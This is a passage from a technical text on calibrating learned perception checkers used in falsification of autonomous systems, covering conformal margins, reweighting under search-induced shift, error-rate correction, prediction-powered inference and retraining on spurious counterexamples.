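Conformal prediction, which Kapoor and colleagues used to set the threshold of an image-based predicate, can also set q. With 99 labelled traces and an error level of 5%, it works as follows:

1. For each trace, compute the absolute error |ρ̂ − ρ| from the checker's value and the true one.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Set q to the 95th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95.

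If a new trace comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is at most q with a probability of at least 95%. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it is at most q if it takes one of the first 95. The guarantee holds for any network and any distribution of errors. With fewer than 19 traces, no finite q gives this guarantee.

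The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. For nine out of ten sets of 99 traces, the true figure lies between about 91% and 98%.

The guarantee also limits the error rate across all traces, not among the reported violations alone. In 10,000 random runs, a 5% error level allows about 500 wrong verdicts. If 0.1% of scenarios contain a real violation, about 10 of those runs will have one, and false reports could outnumber them. Lowering the error level to 0.1% would require at least 999 labelled traces. Even with a margin of q = 2, the tool would still report the spurious violation in the roadside-camera example, because glare produced a score of −3 when the true value was +1.

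Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, used this method to warn of violations during a run. A network predicts the rest of the trajectory, and the margin allows for errors in that prediction. The calculation is the same for perception errors, but the paper's margin covers only errors that make a run look safer than it is, so it protects against false passes. To protect against spurious counterexamples, a falsifier needs a margin for errors that make a run look less safe than it is.

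In tests with an error level of 5%, the margin held for 96 of 100 simulated F-16 flights, after calibration on 5,680 others. It also held for 95 of 100 drives with each of two lane-keeping controllers in CARLA, after calibration on 200. These results match the theory, but the test runs came from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

Lindemann and colleagues also describe a version with a separate margin for each time step, which shows what part of a formula is in doubt. This version divides the error level among the steps. For 300 frames and a total of 5%, it needs at least 5,999 calibration traces, compared with 19 for a single margin on the whole trace. In CARLA, they had only 200 calibration drives, so they used the whole-trace version.

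### Why the margin fails under search

A falsifier breaks the condition that the new trace comes from the same source as the calibration traces. In an earlier example, the true margins averaged 10 metres, and both the margins and the checker's errors had a standard deviation of 3 metres. For random scenarios, a 5% error level gives a q of about 5.9 metres. Only about one random run in 11,000 scores below −5.9 metres, so these runs hardly affect the guarantee, but a falsifier looks for them. Among runs that score −6 metres, the checker's error is within q in only 16% of cases, and 17% are real violations.

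The car-design study has the same problem. Its 95% intervals come from a calibration set, but the search selects designs because their predictions are good. The 95% guarantee may not hold for those designs, and those with overly optimistic predictions may never reach the full simulation.

Statisticians have studied this problem in other fields. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) considers algorithms that choose new test cases using earlier data, while the relationship between a case and its outcome stays the same. A falsifier fits this description as long as nobody changes the car or the checker. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) warns that the mismatch should grow as the optimization continues.

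### Repairing the margin

The simplest fix is to label traces from the region the search has reached. Engineers stop the search, freeze its sampling distribution, draw new scenarios from it, label them and recompute q. The guarantee then holds for further random draws from the same distribution, but not for the lowest-scoring draw, because choosing that draw is another search. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) similarly refines its guarantees for separate regions of the parameter space, under a user-specified distribution.

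A second repair reuses the old traces but gives more weight to those that resemble the searched scenarios. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) summarizes the method, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019. Each trace's weight is the probability of its scenario under the new distribution divided by the scenario's probability under the old one.

For example, low-sun scenarios might make up 5% of the calibration traces but 50% of the searched ones. Each low-sun trace then has a weight of 10, and each of the others about 0.53. The total weight also includes the new trace, whose error is treated as infinite. With 99 calibration traces, a new low-sun trace has about 9% of the total weight. This exceeds the 5% error level, so q is infinite and the tool returns "undecided". It needs about 190 calibration traces to return any other result for a low-sun trace.

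Engineers can calculate these weights for a cross-entropy sampler because it draws from an explicit distribution. Bayesian optimization usually picks a single next scenario, so it has no such distribution unless engineers add randomness. Engineers can also estimate the weights, but according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the difficulty of doing so, particularly in high-dimensional spaces, has limited practical use. In one test in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, replacing exact weights with estimated ones made little difference. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) instead allows for errors in the weights, with prediction bands that widen as the mismatch grows. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) applies weighting to STL formulas learned from labelled trajectories.

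The third repair is to calibrate again after every round of the search. This is necessary if the search uses q, because a new margin changes which scenarios come next. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar loop among interacting controllers, in which updating the margins can invalidate the guarantee behind them. It adds an allowance for how much the errors may change. For a falsifier, ten rounds with 99 new traces each would take 990 labels. If the search returns only 50 reports, labelling them takes less work and checks them directly.

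Adaptive conformal prediction updates the margin after every run instead. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use it to predict collisions of small and full-size racing cars. After each step, the error level changes according to

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where δ is the target, γ is the step size, and eₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers the error level and so widens the next margin. This works for any sequence of scenarios, including one chosen by a search, but it guarantees only a long-run average. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the share of misses after 1,000 runs is certain to be within only 9.6 percentage points of the target. After 10,000 runs, it is within one point.

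A falsifier could meet the 5% target with 950 correct passes and 50 spurious counterexamples. The method also needs the true value after every run, and an engineer who has that doesn't need a learned checker. Lin and colleagues assume their monitor receives the exact positions of the car and the obstacles, so their results don't cover mistakes in perception.

### Correcting the violation rate

Sometimes engineers want to know how often the car violates the requirement, not whether a particular report is real. The reported rate includes false alarms and leaves out missed violations. If θ is the true rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

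reported rate = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (reported rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers now use it for language models that judge other models' answers. In the earlier example of a million random scenarios, the checker flagged 1.089% of runs, with a 1% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate. The correction gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.001, the true rate of 0.1%.

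The answer is exact only because the error rates are exact. The following result uses the same reports but assumes the engineers measured the false alarm rate slightly wrong.

| False alarm rate used | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected violation rate | 0.32% | 0.21% | 0.10% | −0.01% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate doubles the estimate or makes it negative. The miss rate matters much less, since using 20% instead of 10% changes the estimate only to 0.11%.

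If engineers label 1,000 safe runs and find 10 false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected violation rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 0.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate. In this example, that variance is about 12 times what the engineers would get by labelling 1,000 random runs and ignoring the checker. The correction is more useful when violations are common or the false alarm rate is much lower than the violation rate.

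The correction also fails if the checker is barely better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. With a 60% miss rate and a 30% false alarm rate, the denominator is 0.1, so any error in the numerator becomes ten times as large.

Estimates that fall below zero after correction for the checker's errors need careful reporting. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets such estimates to zero. The classifier's false alarm rate of 3.2% comes from 3 errors in 94 labelled pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. The study's confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty, but a reader who saw only the zero would not know about it.

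A checker's report of no violations also proves little. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that recognized only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure and reported no failures in one batch. The paper argues that such a result can't bound the true failure rate without human labels. This is right when the miss rate is unknown, as it is for kinds of failure that nobody has labelled.

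### Rates from searched scenarios

Lee and colleagues emphasize that the correction remains unbiased when the calibration and test data differ. This holds if only the share of violations changes and the checker's error rates stay the same, but a search changes the error rates too. If the search concentrates on glare and the checker falsely reports violations in 30% of the runs, correcting with the old 1% false alarm rate gives a violation rate of about 33%, although the true rate is zero.

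Because the falsifier selects scenarios for their danger, even a correct failure rate for them differs from the rate in ordinary traffic. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) corrects for this with importance sampling. Its search learns to generate accidents more often than a model of normal driving would, then weights the results to estimate the rate in normal driving. A scenario that the search produces 20 times as often as the model would counts as a twentieth of a run. With a learned checker, these weights would correct for the choice of scenarios but not for the checker's false alarms.

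### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many automatic verdicts with a few human labels, without assuming anything about how accurate the automatic verdicts are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it for scientific data in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The estimate is the checker's rate on the unlabelled runs minus the amount by which the checker overstates the rate on the labelled runs.

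In an invented example, a checker reports that a robot dropped a cup in 30% of 10,000 runs. People label another 200 randomly chosen runs and find drops in 22%, while the checker reports drops in 31% of the same runs. The checker overestimates the drop rate by 9 percentage points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 9 = 21%.

The benefit depends on how often the checker and the people agree. If the checker made 22 false alarms and 4 misses on the 200 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4.9 points. With the human labels alone, it would be ±5.7 points, and people would have to label about 270 runs to narrow it to ±4.9.

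A poor checker can also make the estimate worse than one from the human labels alone. Researchers therefore multiply the checker's verdicts by a factor λ in both parts of the estimate, where λ = 0 ignores the checker. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ its variance is no higher than with human labels alone. But in the driving example with 0.1% violations and 1% false alarms, even the best λ would save only about 7% of the labels.

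Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply the method to robot arms, with simulations in place of the checker's verdicts and real trials in place of human labels. They run each real trial in simulation too, to measure the simulator's error. The method needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials to reach similar confidence intervals. They also include a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

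The guarantee requires choosing the real trials at random from the same scenarios as the simulations. If engineers labelled only the falsifier's counterexamples, they would measure the checker's error where it is largest and subtract too much from the overall rate. They can instead label a random sample of the counterexamples to estimate what share is real.

### Retraining the checker on its mistakes

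Once engineers have confirmed that a report is spurious, they have a labelled example of an error, which they can use to improve the checker:

1. Run the search and check its reports against ground truth.
2. Add the spurious ones, with corrected labels, to the checker's training data.
3. Retrain the checker and measure its errors on traces that it hasn't trained on.
4. Run the search again with the new checker.

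In the second step, every spurious report of a pedestrian gets the label "no pedestrian". If most of these reports come from scenes with a low sun, the network may learn that a low sun means nobody is in the road. It would then raise fewer false alarms but miss real pedestrians in the same light, and the next search would not report these misses. The training data therefore also needs low-sun scenes with real pedestrians.

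Extra training on known failures did not help in the TaxiNet experiments, which is a reason for caution. That network was in the aircraft rather than in a checker, but a checker's network can also lose accuracy on ordinary scenes.

Lin and colleagues retrain the network that predicts their cars' motion as conditions change. To keep the network from losing what it has already learned, they store several predictors, each with the kind of data it suits, and choose among them during the run. This method and the adaptive margin together kept recall high and reduced the loss of precision. The result is evidence that a monitor can adapt to new conditions, but not that retraining removes the errors a falsifier exploits.

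Retraining may have worked even if a second search returns as many spurious reports as the first. Suppose glare causes false alarms in 1% of scenarios, wet roads in 0.5% and shadows in 0.2%. The first search finds 50 false alarms caused by glare. If retraining removes that error, the next search may find 50 caused by wet roads, although the overall false alarm rate has fallen from 1.7% to 0.7%.

To find out whether retraining has replaced old errors with new ones, engineers can run the previous version of the checker on the new spurious reports. If it makes the same mistakes, the errors predate retraining and the first search did not reach them. If it classifies the runs correctly, retraining introduced the errors. This comparison covers only false alarms, so engineers also need to run both versions on known violations, such as planted hazards, to see whether the new one misses more.

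Each retrained checker also needs a new q and new error rates, because the old ones describe a different network. Engineers can't reuse the spurious reports for this calibration, since the network has trained on them and will probably make smaller errors on them than on other inputs.
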